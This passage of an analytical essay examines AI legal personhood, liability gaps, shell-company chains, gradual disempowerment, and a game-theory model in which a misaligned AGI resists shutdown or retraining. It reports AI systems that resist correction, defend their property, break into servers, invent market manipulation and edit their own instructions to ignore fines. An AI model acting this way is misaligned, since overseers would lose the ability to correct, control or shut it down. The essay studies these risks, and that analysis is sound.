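An ordinary company must pay damages to the people it injures. Its owners bear the cost because their shares lose value, and they lose their whole stake if the company goes bankrupt. Managers who commit crimes can go to prison. Employees are also personally liable for injuries they wrongfully cause at work, even if the employer has to pay too. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a legal system that could punish Walmart but not an employee who murdered people there. Walmart can rarely foresee such a crime, but the employee can choose not to commit it.

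When an AI system makes a company's decisions, a court can still take damages from the company's bank account. If the company has owners, they can still lose their stake, but they may not know enough about the system to prevent the harm.

Personal penalties such as prison mostly stop working when an algorithm controls the entity. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, quotes LoPucki's further point that friends and relatives can put pressure on a human controller but not on an algorithm. Courts sometimes make the people behind a company pay its debts, but if an AI owns the company, there may be no such people. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, doubts that a court would find much to punish in that case.

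The main remaining deterrent is the threat to the company's own assets, and it depends on how much the company has.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Liability deters a company only up to the value of the assets a court can seize. Pearson credits Steven Shavell with formalizing the judgment-proof problem decades ago.

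Suppose Ana's system has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing the $10 million leak. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. If the company running the system has only $100,000, that is the most it can lose, so its expected liability is 1 per cent of $100,000, or $1,000 a year. The guests bear the other $99,000 of expected harm.

A yearly security audit would cost $20,000 and halve the risk, preventing $50,000 of expected harm. The audit is therefore worth buying, but it would save the company itself only $500.

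| Company's assets | Expected yearly liability without the audit | Yearly saving from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| $1 million | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| $4 million | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| $10 million | $100,000 | $50,000 |

The audit would pay for itself only if the company had at least $4 million of assets. Small companies run by people have the same problem, though their managers may also worry about prison or their reputation, or not want to hurt anyone. A developer could train an AI manager to be careful regardless of how much the company could lose. The owner would then be relying on the training, because the threat of a lawsuit would add very little.

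### Splitting one business into many companies

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank studies how AI personhood would affect this problem in *Personhood for AI Entities*, abstracted in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He treats personhood as a grant of limited liability and a separate pool of assets, and asks when this is compatible with efficient care, which roughly means taking every precaution that prevents more harm than it costs.

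AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business among many companies that each hold little capital. Zucca concludes that this makes capital requirements for each company ineffective.

Suppose the law requires $100,000 of capital for each AI system in use. Ana runs 100 systems, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, and she must set aside $10 million however she organizes the business. If one company runs all the systems, victims can claim the whole $10 million in any year with an accident. That happens in about 63 per cent of years, so the company's expected liability is about $6.3 million a year. If she forms a hundred companies with one system each, the victims of each accident can claim only $100,000, and the total expected liability falls to $100,000 a year.

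Zucca also finds that owners keep most of the liability shield when each company has a few units. In Ana's case, ten companies with ten systems each would have a total expected liability of about $960,000, less than a tenth of the expected harm. Delaware's draft sets minimum capital for each company separately, so it could have the same weakness if one owner were allowed to form many AICs.

### When every company runs the same model

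Insurers can cover large risks by pooling them, because most policyholders do not have accidents in the same year. Zucca points out that pooling fails when many AI entities run on the same model, since a single defect can make all of them cause harm at once.

The model's developer then has decisive influence over safety, but Zucca finds that it bears only a small fraction of the harm under current liability rules. In American negligence law, for example, victims often struggle to recover purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should compensate economic or emotional injury when a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build products) behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong.

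Zucca compares the arrangement to securitization, in which a lender bundles loans and sells investors claims on the repayments. The developer is like the lender, and the victims are like investors with senior claims, who are paid first but still lose money if the losses are large enough. Unlike investors, who can study the loans and demand a higher return for the risk, hotel guests cannot charge anyone for the chance that a booking system will leak their card details.

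Rules for securitizations require the lender to keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. A similar rule for AI developers could be far too weak. Suppose that 1,000 companies with $100,000 each run the same model, and that each year there is a 1-in-250 chance that a hidden defect makes every company cause $10 million of harm. The total harm would be $10 billion, of which the companies could pay only $100 million. The expected harm is $40 million a year, so the developer should remove the defect if it could do so for $5 million a year. But if the developer were liable for only 5 per cent of what the companies could not pay, it would expect to pay about $2 million a year, and would save money by leaving the defect in place.

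Zucca notes that the 5 per cent minimum serves a different purpose, but he uses it to show how far existing practice is from efficient care. By his calculation, the developer would have to retain nearly all the loss the companies could not pay. If nobody could observe the developer's safety work, it would have to bear the full harm its defects cause.

Stricter capital rules might not solve the problem either. Under the 99.5 per cent rule used in insurance regulation, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 1 in 200 years. The 1-in-250 defect is rarer than that, so the rule might require no capital for it. Removing it would then not lower anyone's capital requirement. Zucca concludes that such rules can offer almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

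He proposes keeping limited liability for AI entities but adding up liability across all entities under common control. Developers would be liable for harm caused by defects in their models and would have to hold capital to pay for it. Regulators would judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether they keep companies solvent.

Adding up liability would undo Ana's splitting, because her victims could claim against all $10 million. It would work less well for AI owners that share a model but have no common controller. Developer liability is more promising because it falls on the business that can fix the defect. However, few developers could pay $10 billion, so the developer might be judgment-proof too unless the capital requirement was very large. Courts would also have to decide who counts as the developer when someone has retrained a model or merged it with another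 person's, a problem Pearson raises.

### Criminals and chains of shell companies

Ana splits her business to save money, but LoPucki expected criminals to be the first to put companies under an algorithm's control. Yampolskiy quotes his list of motives, which includes terrorism, curiosity and avoiding liability. A founder could tell the algorithm to maximize profit, let it choose the methods, and give up control on the day of the launch.

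LoPucki thought such a company would be more dangerous than one run by a criminal, because almost any human controller would stop short of utter ruthlessness. It could also copy itself. He wrote that in some places founders could register a company in as little as an hour for as little as seventy dollars. If copies existed in three jurisdictions, each would be a separate legal person, and an order dissolving one or seizing another's assets would not affect the third.

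Yampolskiy adds the idea of a "suicidal corporation", created by another company to carry out a legal or illegal task and then cease to exist. An AI owner with $50 million could form a subsidiary with $1,000, which forms another, and so on. The last company in the chain does the dangerous work and sends its revenue back up as licence fees. Anyone hurt by that work finds that the company has a few hundred dollars and belongs to another company, perhaps in a country that doesn't enforce foreign judgments.

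People already build such chains of companies, and courts can respond by reversing transfers that a debtor made to keep assets from creditors, or by making a parent company pay if it used a subsidiary for fraud. But a court may need months to investigate each company, while forming a thousand new ones would cost $70,000 at LoPucki's price. Investigators can also question or prosecute someone at the end of a chain that people built, but they might find only software at the end of one built by an AI system.

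Arbel and colleagues reject LoPucki's call to ban companies run by algorithms and instead propose the "A-corp", an AI-run company with identifiable human owners. It could act only by presenting a digital certificate, so investigators could trace each of its actions to its owners. To stop companies from moving to lenient countries, their proposal would make following the rules a condition of access to American markets and computing power. This would probably work for businesses that need American customers. Criminals who can use stolen certificates or their own hardware would be harder to reach, and Pearson expects such systems to catch mainly agents that already obeyed most laws.

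### Whether personhood would fill a liability gap

Supporters of AI personhood argue that it would give victims a party to sue. Scherer (2016), in *If AI Systems Can Be “Persons,” What Rights Should They Have?*, writes that an AI system's own assets would be an "obvious source of funds" for victims. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes using an operating company to own assets, make contracts and answer in court.

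The case for holding an AI system itself liable is strongest when the victim can't find a ​person to sue. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then injures someone, there may be no responsible person to find. They compare it to a ship whose owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law lets a victim sue the ship itself, and a court can arrest and sell it to pay the claim. Similarly, a court could seize an AI system's operating capital or "arrest" its core software.

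A ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time. An AI system's software may be worth nothing to a buyer if anyone can download it, and there may be another copy of the system elsewhere. The comparison works better for the system's money and hardware, if a court can find them.

Most AI systems still have a person or company behind them that a victim could sue. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Pearson accepts that OpenAI would be a clear target if Hugging Face sued. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that tort law needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul. For instance, courts could treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers an AI system called Orphan that leaves its parent company and forms its own company. The law could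 still hold the parent strictly liable for what Orphan does, meaning that the victim would not have to prove fault.

Personhood could even leave victims worse off by releasing defendants who would otherwise have to pay. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes proposals to make an AI system a legal person, require it to be insured, and hold its human creators liable only for egregious conduct. If the insurance covered $1 million of the $10 million leak, the guests could not recover the other $9 million from the developer unless its conduct was egregious. Chesterman warns that people could hide behind "synthetic fronts".

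A related proposal by Batenka would give an AI system more legal personhood, and its developer more protection from liability, as the system proved more capable. *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models* objects that this would encourage developers to release highly autonomous systems, because those systems would give them the most protection.

A legislature could avoid these problems by letting victims sue the AI entity while preserving their claims against its developer or user. Victims could then also collect from the entity's assets, which would matter most when everyone else liable was dead, bankrupt or out of reach.

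### When a fine would deter an AI system

Arbel and colleagues think that holding only humans liable cannot deter enough harm. They cite a 2025 experiment in which AI agents trained to trade shares developed pump-and-dump schemes, where a trader pushes up a share's price before selling it, without being asked to. A careful user may be unable to foresee such behaviour, and checking every decision would cost more than the agent was worth. They therefore want penalties that affect the AI system's own plans.

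An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. If it runs an A-corp and a court takes half the company's money, it can do less of what it set out to do. By this reasoning, the system will avoid harmful acts that cost the company more than they earn it, even if it does not respect the law.

If an illegal scheme would earn $1 million and investigators catch one in ten such schemes, a fine has to exceed $10 million to make the scheme unprofitable on average. But an entity with only $100,000 can't pay more than that, so a $10 million fine deters it no more than a $100,000 one, and an entity close to bankruptcy may have no money left to pay any fine. An AI system that owns $50 million has more reason to be careful, as long as a court can seize its wealth. Letting AI systems accumulate property could therefore make fines more effective, though it would also increase machines'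 share of wealth.

The fine also has to fall on the right entity. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, one of whom always gets blamed for what the other does. If the guilty twin doesn't care about her sister, punishing the sister won't deter her. If each twin is happy whenever either succeeds, one can give away her assets and confess to everything while the other carries on. Copies of an AI system could do the same if they shared a goal. Arbel and colleagues expect the managers of an A-corp to protect its money by sharing control only with systems that have the same goals, which would mean that a fine affects the whole group. Pearson replies that an agent could operate through many companies or without one, in which case fining a single company would have only a fraction of the intended effect.

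Finally, the system has to care about losing money. Pearson thinks most agents would, since even one that only wanted to read Proust all day would have to pay for computing power. But an agent able to edit its own instructions might tell itself to ignore fines, which would probably leave it poorer but also harder to control.

Arbel and colleagues say their simulation shows real language models responding to changes in legal penalties. This is some evidence that a model can take a stated penalty into account, but weaker evidence about a system that has its own money and predicts it can avoid detection. Pearson expects fines to work best on agents that already mostly behave well, as speeding tickets do on ordinary drivers, and to do little to stop a determined, misaligned one. Fines could also backfire by teaching an agent that it may cause harm as long as it pays.

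Even if the fine fails to deter, the money can compensate victims, though not for every harm. As Pearson notes, an agent that publishes a client's psychiatric records cannot pay to make them private again.

### Why careless owners could outgrow careful ones

Suppose two AI owners each start with $1 million, run the same booking business and earn 10 per cent a year before the costs of safety and accidents. The first buys a security audit, which costs 2 per cent of its wealth each year, and keeps all its assets where victims can claim them. With the audit, it has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of losing everything, so its wealth grows by 7.5 per cent a year on average. The second skips the audit and puts only a tenth of its wealth in the company that runs the system. It has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing that tenth, so its wealth grows by 9.9 per cent a year on average. If the business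 and its risks grow in proportion, after thirty years the careless owner has about $17 million on average and the careful one about $8.8 million.

A company normally becomes more careful as it grows, because it has more to lose. The second owner avoids this pressure by keeping most of its wealth out of the victims' reach, however rich it becomes. Human owners can do the same, but an AI owner could reinvest the money it saves for much longer.

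Arbel and colleagues expect competition to improve behaviour, since badly governed A-corps would waste their resources and run out of money. That is plausible for mistakes that hurt the company itself, but when the harm falls on strangers, competition rewards companies that take fewer precautions. Pearson fears that the most ruthless agents would end up with the most capital, and that others would have to copy them to keep up.

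Pearson also thinks reputation could act as a restraint, because most wealth comes from repeated dealings and a bad reputation drives away business. A hotel could refuse to buy from a company that has a record of leaks or too little money to pay for one. The hotel's guests usually can't do the same, because they don't know which company runs the booking system.

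## How property could turn into political power that is hard to take back

If AI systems that own property caused harm, a legislature could tighten liability rules, raise their taxes or withdraw their rights. But systems that had already grown rich could spend money to prevent all three.

### How money becomes influence

Lobbying is cheap compared with the wealth it can protect. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in American politics, counted about $4.4 billion in federal lobbying spending in 2024. If AI systems owned $1 trillion, well under 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and earned 10 per cent a year on it, they could match that spending with less than 5 per cent of their annual profit.

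However, money does not reliably buy laws. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why companies spend so little on American politics when the policies at stake are worth so much more. They found little sign that campaign donations change legislators' votes. Companies may also hold back because a favourable law helps competitors who paid nothing towards it. AI systems that owned property, ran on the same model and shared its goals might not mind which of them paid.

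A rich owner can also buy news outlets, as Jeff Bezos did when he paid $250 million for the Washington Post in 2013. Brakel adds that speaking takes people time and effort but takes an AI system almost none, so AI systems with free-speech rights could flood public debate. He expects these systems to sue over even modest rules, such as a duty to label AI-generated content, and thinks they might sometimes win.

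Yampolskiy expects an AI system in charge of a company to search the law for loopholes and to overwhelm opponents with lawsuits, much as hackers overload a website with traffic. He assumes the company could represent itself, but American courts generally require a company to appear through a licensed lawyer. A judge can punish that lawyer for frivolous claims. The system could still draft a thousand plausible claims for a lawyer to sign, and a small government agency might settle because it could not afford to answer them all.

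### Why governments have needed their people

Governments also have a reason to please whoever pays for them. Much of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) rests on this dependence. The title refers to a process in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy and the state as AI replaces their participation, with no sudden takeover.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. Kulveit and colleagues think people have at least as much influence simply because institutions need them. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of total output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Companies therefore have to attract workers and make things people want, even if no law requires it.

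States have needed people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments' investment in education and the rule of law contributed to democracy two generations later. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

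AI could weaken all of these dependencies. Taxes on AI systems' profits could replace taxes on wages, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might disobey. AI systems could replace officials who now use their judgement when applying a rule would be cruel. People might still have the vote, but a government would have less to lose by ignoring their wishes.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. A government with enough oil money can pay for the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing people heavily. Democracy would not necessarily fail, since Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But AI owners could be harder to govern than an oil field, because an AI owner that paid a fifth of a country's taxes could bargain with the government by threatening to move its business abroad.

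### How losing influence in one area leads to losses in others

Governments can correct markets, and voters can correct governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections between markets, governments and voters can also spread harm. For example, tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence legislation and public attitudes to smoking.

Suppose AI owners earn most of a country's income and the legislature considers a tax on their capital. They pay for advertisements against the tax, and the tax fails to pass. They then reinvest the money it would have cost them, so they have more to spend on the next campaign. People whose wages have fallen have less to give to the unions, newspapers and parties that might oppose them. If people also get most of their news and advice from AI systems, they may hear fewer arguments for the tax.

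A government could make up for lost wages by taxing AI owners and paying every citizen an income. But citizens would then depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people's economic security would depend on their control of the state.

Disempowerment can be relative, where people stay prosperous but decide less and less, or absolute, where they struggle to get necessities. Companies could hand decisions to AI systems because their competitors had done so, and governments could do the same to keep up with rival states. Either kind of disempowerment could therefore happen without an AI system plotting against anyone.

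### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but not feedback that slows it, such as people noticing what is happening to them and organizing. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička thinks the professionals whom AI displaces may organize better than earlier workers did. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths, which would make a uniform worldwide decline unlikely.

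Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that a state with advanced AI might stop unrest before it put any pressure on the government. Jedlička replies, in effect, that they assume the point about unrest and barely explore what a serious conflict would look like.

He is right that a theory of social change should include resistance, but his examples also fit the mechanism he criticises. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the machines stayed. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI because the studios could not easily make programmes without them. If a studio could replace every striking writer, a strike would do it little harm. Resistance is therefore most likely to work while employers and governments still need people.

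Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in a comment on the forum LessWrong. He doubted that disempowerment of this kind would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its designers intend, because people could then ask their systems to warn them and represent their interests. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend developing AI delegates to do this, but they think obedient systems are not enough, since a system that faithfully serves one company can still help to weaken everyone else. Greenblatt's objection is less reassuring when AI systems own property, because an AI owner works for itself rather than for a person.

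### How American companies gained constitutional rights

Rights can also grow after a legislature grants them. American companies started with little more than the right to own property, make contracts and go to court, and then used lawsuits to gain constitutional protections. Earle (2026), in *AI Consciousness Could Become A Regulatory Moat*, traces this process to the Dartmouth College case of 1819.

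| Year | Supreme Court case | What the Court decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1819 | Dartmouth College v. Woodward | A state could not rewrite a college's charter, because the charter was a contract |
| 1888 | Pembina v. Pennsylvania | A company is a "person" with a right to equal protection of the laws |
| 1906 | Hale v. Henkel | A company has protection against unreasonable searches, but no right to refuse to incriminate itself |
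| 1978 | First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti | Companies may spend money on referendum campaigns |
| 2010 | Citizens United v. FEC | Companies may spend unlimited sums on their own advertisements for or against candidates |

The Court gave little thought to extending equal protection to companies. Before the argument in an 1886 railway tax case, the chief justice remarked that the justices all believed companies had this protection. The court reporter put the remark in his summary, and the justices later treated the question as settled.

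Citizens United, a non-profit company, wanted to distribute and advertise a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries. Federal law prohibited companies from paying for such broadcasts shortly before an election. The Supreme Court struck down the ban by five votes to four, reasoning that the government may not restrict political speech just because the speaker is a company. Companies still cannot give money to candidates for federal office, but they can give unlimited sums to super PACs, groups that campaign independently of the candidates. Yampolskiy's description of the ruling as allowing unrestricted donations to politicians is therefore inaccurate.

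American companies have free speech rights. An AI with the ordinary rights of an American company might therefore have a claim to spend money on elections, even if the legislature had only wanted to let it own a bank account. Brakel writes that the "thin" personhood of companies stops well short of free speech, which may be true in many other countries.

Courts could still reject the claim. In Citizens United, the majority described companies as associations of citizens, and an AI owner has no citizens in it. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform that leaves content decisions to an AI tool is making the kind of human choice protected by the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

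However, in the 1978 referendum case the Court emphasized the public's interest in hearing speech, whoever the speaker is. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes a wrongful-death suit in which Character.AI made a similar argument, that its users had a First Amendment right to receive its chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway did not accept the argument in May 2025, but an AI owner could try it again in another court.

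### Testing the slippery-slope argument

With the details that Hoel gives in his own essay, the "rights monster" argument of Hoel and Aguirre runs roughly as follows:

1. A legislature allows AI systems to run or own companies.
2. The AI systems can then use all of a company's rights, including political spending.
3. Some AI systems use these rights to demand more.
4. People and courts give way, until AI systems have nearly all the rights of human beings, including the vote.
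5. AI systems copy themselves until they outnumber human voters.

An AI system that runs a company would not always be free to use the company's political rights. Under Delaware's draft, the owner could close the company if its AI manager spent the profits on election advertisements. If the AI system owned the company itself, no person above it could do this. LoPucki, whom Yampolskiy quotes, lists privacy, equal protection and free speech among the rights an algorithm could exercise through a company, but says only that it could "perhaps" spend money on campaigns.

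Some AI systems might plausibly ask for more rights, since more rights would help with many goals. They would also have human allies. Brakel reports that the United Foundation for AI Rights already compares bans on AI personhood to laws that denied women the vote. Earle suspects that AI companies also have a commercial motive to support such rights. If the law treated advanced AI systems as entities with interests of their own, it might require licences and audits that would keep out competitors.

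The move from company rights to human rights is the weakest part of the argument. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77 per cent of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and only 11 per cent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The European Parliament once suggested electronic personhood but later dropped the idea. Lawmakers can grant the rights in the bundle separately, as Leibo and colleagues also argue, so a right to own property does not have to come with a right to vote.

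The reasons lawmakers give for granting AI systems property rights also matter. Fasel, in *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, thinks the main threat to people's status comes from basing robots' rights on the robots' individual characteristics. If a legislature says that an AI system may own property because it is intelligent, advocates can argue that the next system is intelligent enough to vote. That argument has much less support if the legislature's only stated reason is that ownership makes trade easier.

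Public opinion could change, however. Infobae's *¿Las IA podrán llegar a ser conscientes?* (2026) reports that almost one in five Americans aged 18 to 29 say they have had a continuing personal friendship with a chatbot, and predicts that such attachments will lead to calls to protect AI systems' welfare. Over a hundred people attended a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet after Anthropic retired the model, according to Brakel. Local elections in the City of London also provide a small precedent for business votes, since companies there appoint voters in proportion to the size of their workforce, though those voters are people.

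If AI systems got one vote per copy, they would quickly win elections. About 155 million people voted in the 2024 American presidential election, fewer than the 171 million frontier agents in Epoch AI's highest estimate. But human voters would probably refuse to allow it, because this arithmetic is so easy to understand.

Hoel and Aguirre's conclusion therefore does not follow from the steps about voting. A shorter and stronger argument is that AI systems that own property could turn their wealth into lobbying, advertising and tax payments that a government cannot do without. They could do this with the rights companies already have, without anyone needing to mistake them for human beings.

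### Why the rights would be hard to withdraw

The Fifth Amendment requires the American government to pay just compensation, usually the market value, when it takes private property. If AI systems owned $5 trillion of land, factories and data centres and the government took all of it, taxpayers would have to pay $5 trillion, and the AI systems would be as rich as before but hold cash. A tax does not normally require compensation, so a government could reduce AI wealth more easily by taxing it for many years than by seizing it.

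A legislature could also repeal the law that made the AI owner a legal person. The Dartmouth College case would be an obstacle, but American states soon responded by writing a power of repeal into company charters and statutes. In Greenwood v. Freight Company (1881), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts repeal a company's charter under such a clause. The Court added that repeal does not destroy the property a company has acquired, which remains for its creditors and shareholders.

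If an AI system lost its right to own property, it would have no shareholders to receive what was left after its creditors were paid. The state might be able to claim the remainder, as it usually can with property that has no owner. The AI system would presumably argue in court that it was entitled to the money itself. Lawmakers could avoid much of this dispute if the law granting the right also gave the state the remaining assets, or if that law had a sunset clause.

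Contracts would also make property harder to take back. If Ana's website business had become an AI owner, hotels would have paid it for a year of service, a bank would have lent it money and a pension fund might hold its bonds. None of them would have done anything wrong. The government could keep the business running while it paid them, but doing this for a hundred thousand businesses at once would be a huge task.

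Many people would also lose income. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of workers, suppliers and service firms whose livelihoods depend on the growth of AI. If AI owners paid rent to farmers and interest to retired people, they could join the bloc too. Its members could vote against withdrawal without believing that AI systems were conscious or deserved anything.

AI systems that own property would probably resist too, since money helps with almost any goal. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio says in The Hans India's *AI Rights Debate* that frontier models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments. This is only indirect evidence that they would defend their property, because a system can lose its property and keep running. But a system that expected to lose its assets could lobby against the bill, challenge it in court or move its money to a friendlier country before the vote.

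Kulveit and colleagues include limits on ownership by AI systems among their possible remedies, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit people forgo under a limit, the stronger their incentive to evade it. A country that imposed strict limits on its own could also fall behind countries that did not.

### How Britain took power back from the East India Company

Britain eventually took power away from the English East India Company, which had become a government. Elizabeth I chartered the company in 1600 to trade with Asia. Its army won control of Bengal at the battle of Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. The taxes paid for soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. By the early nineteenth century the company had about 200,000 soldiers.

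The East India Company also had power in Britain. A parliamentary inquiry in 1695 found that it had bribed politicians, and in the next century its shareholders and officials back from India sat in the House of Commons. In 1783 the politician Charles James Fox proposed to put the company under commissioners named by Parliament. The company protested that his bill violated its charter and property rights, and the House of Lords rejected the bill after George III turned peers against it.

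Parliament took control in stages. When the company ran short of money in 1772 and asked for a loan, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and in 1773 passed an act that regulated its government in India. From 1784 a board of ministers supervised its political decisions. Parliament ended its monopoly on most trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over its territories and army in 1858. As in Java, this only replaced one ruler of the local people with another. The company dissolved in 1874.

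Lawmakers could reproduce some of the circumstances that helped Parliament. The company's charter had to be renewed about every twenty years, which gave Parliament regular opportunities to impose new terms. The rights of AI systems that own property could expire in the same way. Merchants excluded by the monopoly lobbied against the company, and human-owned businesses would have similar reasons to lobby against these AI systems, though they would have less money for lobbying as their share of the economy fell.

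In the early nineteenth century, duties on tea imported by the East India Company supplied roughly a tenth of the British government's revenue. Parliament could still end the company's monopoly because other merchants could import tea and pay the same duties. A government that depended on taxes from AI systems that owned data centres could likewise transfer the data centres to human owners and tax those owners, as long as the AI systems inside kept working.

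Other conditions would be harder to reproduce. Parliament got its first real control because the company needed a loan, but an AI owner that reinvested its profits and kept large reserves might never need one. Parliament also bought the shareholders' cooperation. The 1833 act guaranteed them 10.5 per cent a year out of Indian taxes and let the government buy them out later at twice the face value of their shares. This satisfied the shareholders because they wanted a comfortable income. An AI owner might want unlimited growth instead, and a generous payment would leave it with the wealth the government was trying to reduce.

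The company also acted through people who lived under British law. Most of its officials and soldiers accepted the Crown as their new employer, although thousands of its European soldiers protested. If an AI owner had no human staff, a government would have to seize the hardware or rely on the AI systems to hand over the assets. It could cut off the electricity to a data centre at home within hours, far faster than an order from London could reach Calcutta in 1773, but it could not shut down copies or seize assets in a country that refused to help.

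Most importantly, the British state could govern Britain without the company. It collected most of its taxes from other people and businesses, and it had its own army and navy. Even so, 85 years passed between the first regulating act and the Crown's takeover. A government that waited until AI owners paid most of its taxes and ran much of its administration would start from a far weaker position.

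## The argument that these rights would make people safer

Salib and Goldstein accept that contract and property rights would make AI systems more powerful, but they support these rights because they expect an AGI without them to end up in a violent conflict with people. Their argument concerns AGIs that are too strong for people to control reliably but not strong enough to be sure of winning a fight. It also assumes that these AGIs are at least partly misaligned and can plan around what people are likely to do.

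### Why each side would attack first

Under present law, an AGI would belong to the company that built it. If the AGI were misaligned, the company would want to switch it off or retrain it, because the company pays for its computing time and gains nothing from the part the AGI spends on its own goals. A system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. But an AGI cannot achieve its goal if the company deletes it or trains the goal away, so it has a reason to resist. The police and perhaps the army would help the company, so the AGI would have to plan to fight them too.

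Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between people and the AGI, in which each can attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by people include shutting the AGI down, retraining it and totally controlling it. An attack by the AGI is anything that would permanently stop people from interfering. Neither side gains much from a limited attack, since the other could recover and strike back. Each cell lists the AGI's payoff first.

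| | People attack | People leave the AGI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AGI leaves people alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack the AGI, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying peaceful. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Attacking is the better choice either way, and people face the same payoffs. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both stayed peaceful.

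Threatening the AGI with punishment would not help, because a fine would not make things worse for a system that already expects people to switch it off.

The company's side of the game is realistic, since software companies replace old versions all the time. It is less certain that an AGI could resist effectively. If people could switch it off reliably and easily, they would face no dilemma. The safety case for the rights therefore matters only if technical methods of controlling AGI fail or become doubtful.

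### Why a right not to be switched off would fail

A legislature could instead forbid owners to delete or reprogram an AGI without good reason, while still letting them make it work all day on their projects. In Salib and Goldstein's model, if people exploit the AGI and it obeys, it then gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AGI now does better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000, and people do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000.

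This keeps the peace only while people exploit the AGI. If they became kinder and left it alone, it could gain 5,000 from a surprise attack.

The peace also depends on a narrow range of payoffs. The AGI must get more than 1,000 or it will fight, and people must keep more than 3,000 or they will stop exploiting it, so together they need more than 4,000. The original game has 5,000 to divide, which is enough. When Salib and Goldstein lower the total to 3,999, no division satisfies both sides. Each side still has the same reason to attack first, but the right can no longer prevent it.

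Even with suitable payoffs, the AGI would have reason to doubt people's promise to leave it running. A right not to be switched off is zero-sum, so whatever the AGI gains from it, people lose. People would be tempted to break the promise whenever keeping it became a burden. If they expected the AGI to grow stronger, they would also be tempted to attack while they could still win. Historians have explained some wars this way, including the First World War.

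### How small contracts change the payoffs

A peace treaty between people and an AGI would not solve the problem, because no court would be left to hear the case if the AGI broke the treaty and won. A court could, however, enforce a contract to supply one vaccine.

In Salib and Goldstein's example, a seller has goods worth 1 to her, a buyer values them at 6, and they agree on a price of 3. Each ends up with 3 if both keep the bargain. If no court will enforce the bargain, each expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade and each is left with 1.

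An AGI could trade in the same way, for example by designing a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goal. Today such a deal would be worthless to it, because its owner could take the computing time and forbid further deals.

In each round of the new game, both sides can choose between a trade worth 3 to each and an attack worth up to 5,000. An attack can be worth far more than a single trade, but it ends all trading. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have taken by force.

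Salib and Goldstein think people could credibly promise to honour an AGI's contracts, but not its right to stay switched on. People also gain from the contracts, so the AGI can see that keeping these promises is in people's own interest.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. This evidence supports the general idea, but none of the groups could copy themselves or expect to stop needing the other's labour soon.

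### Whether trade would pay more than seizure

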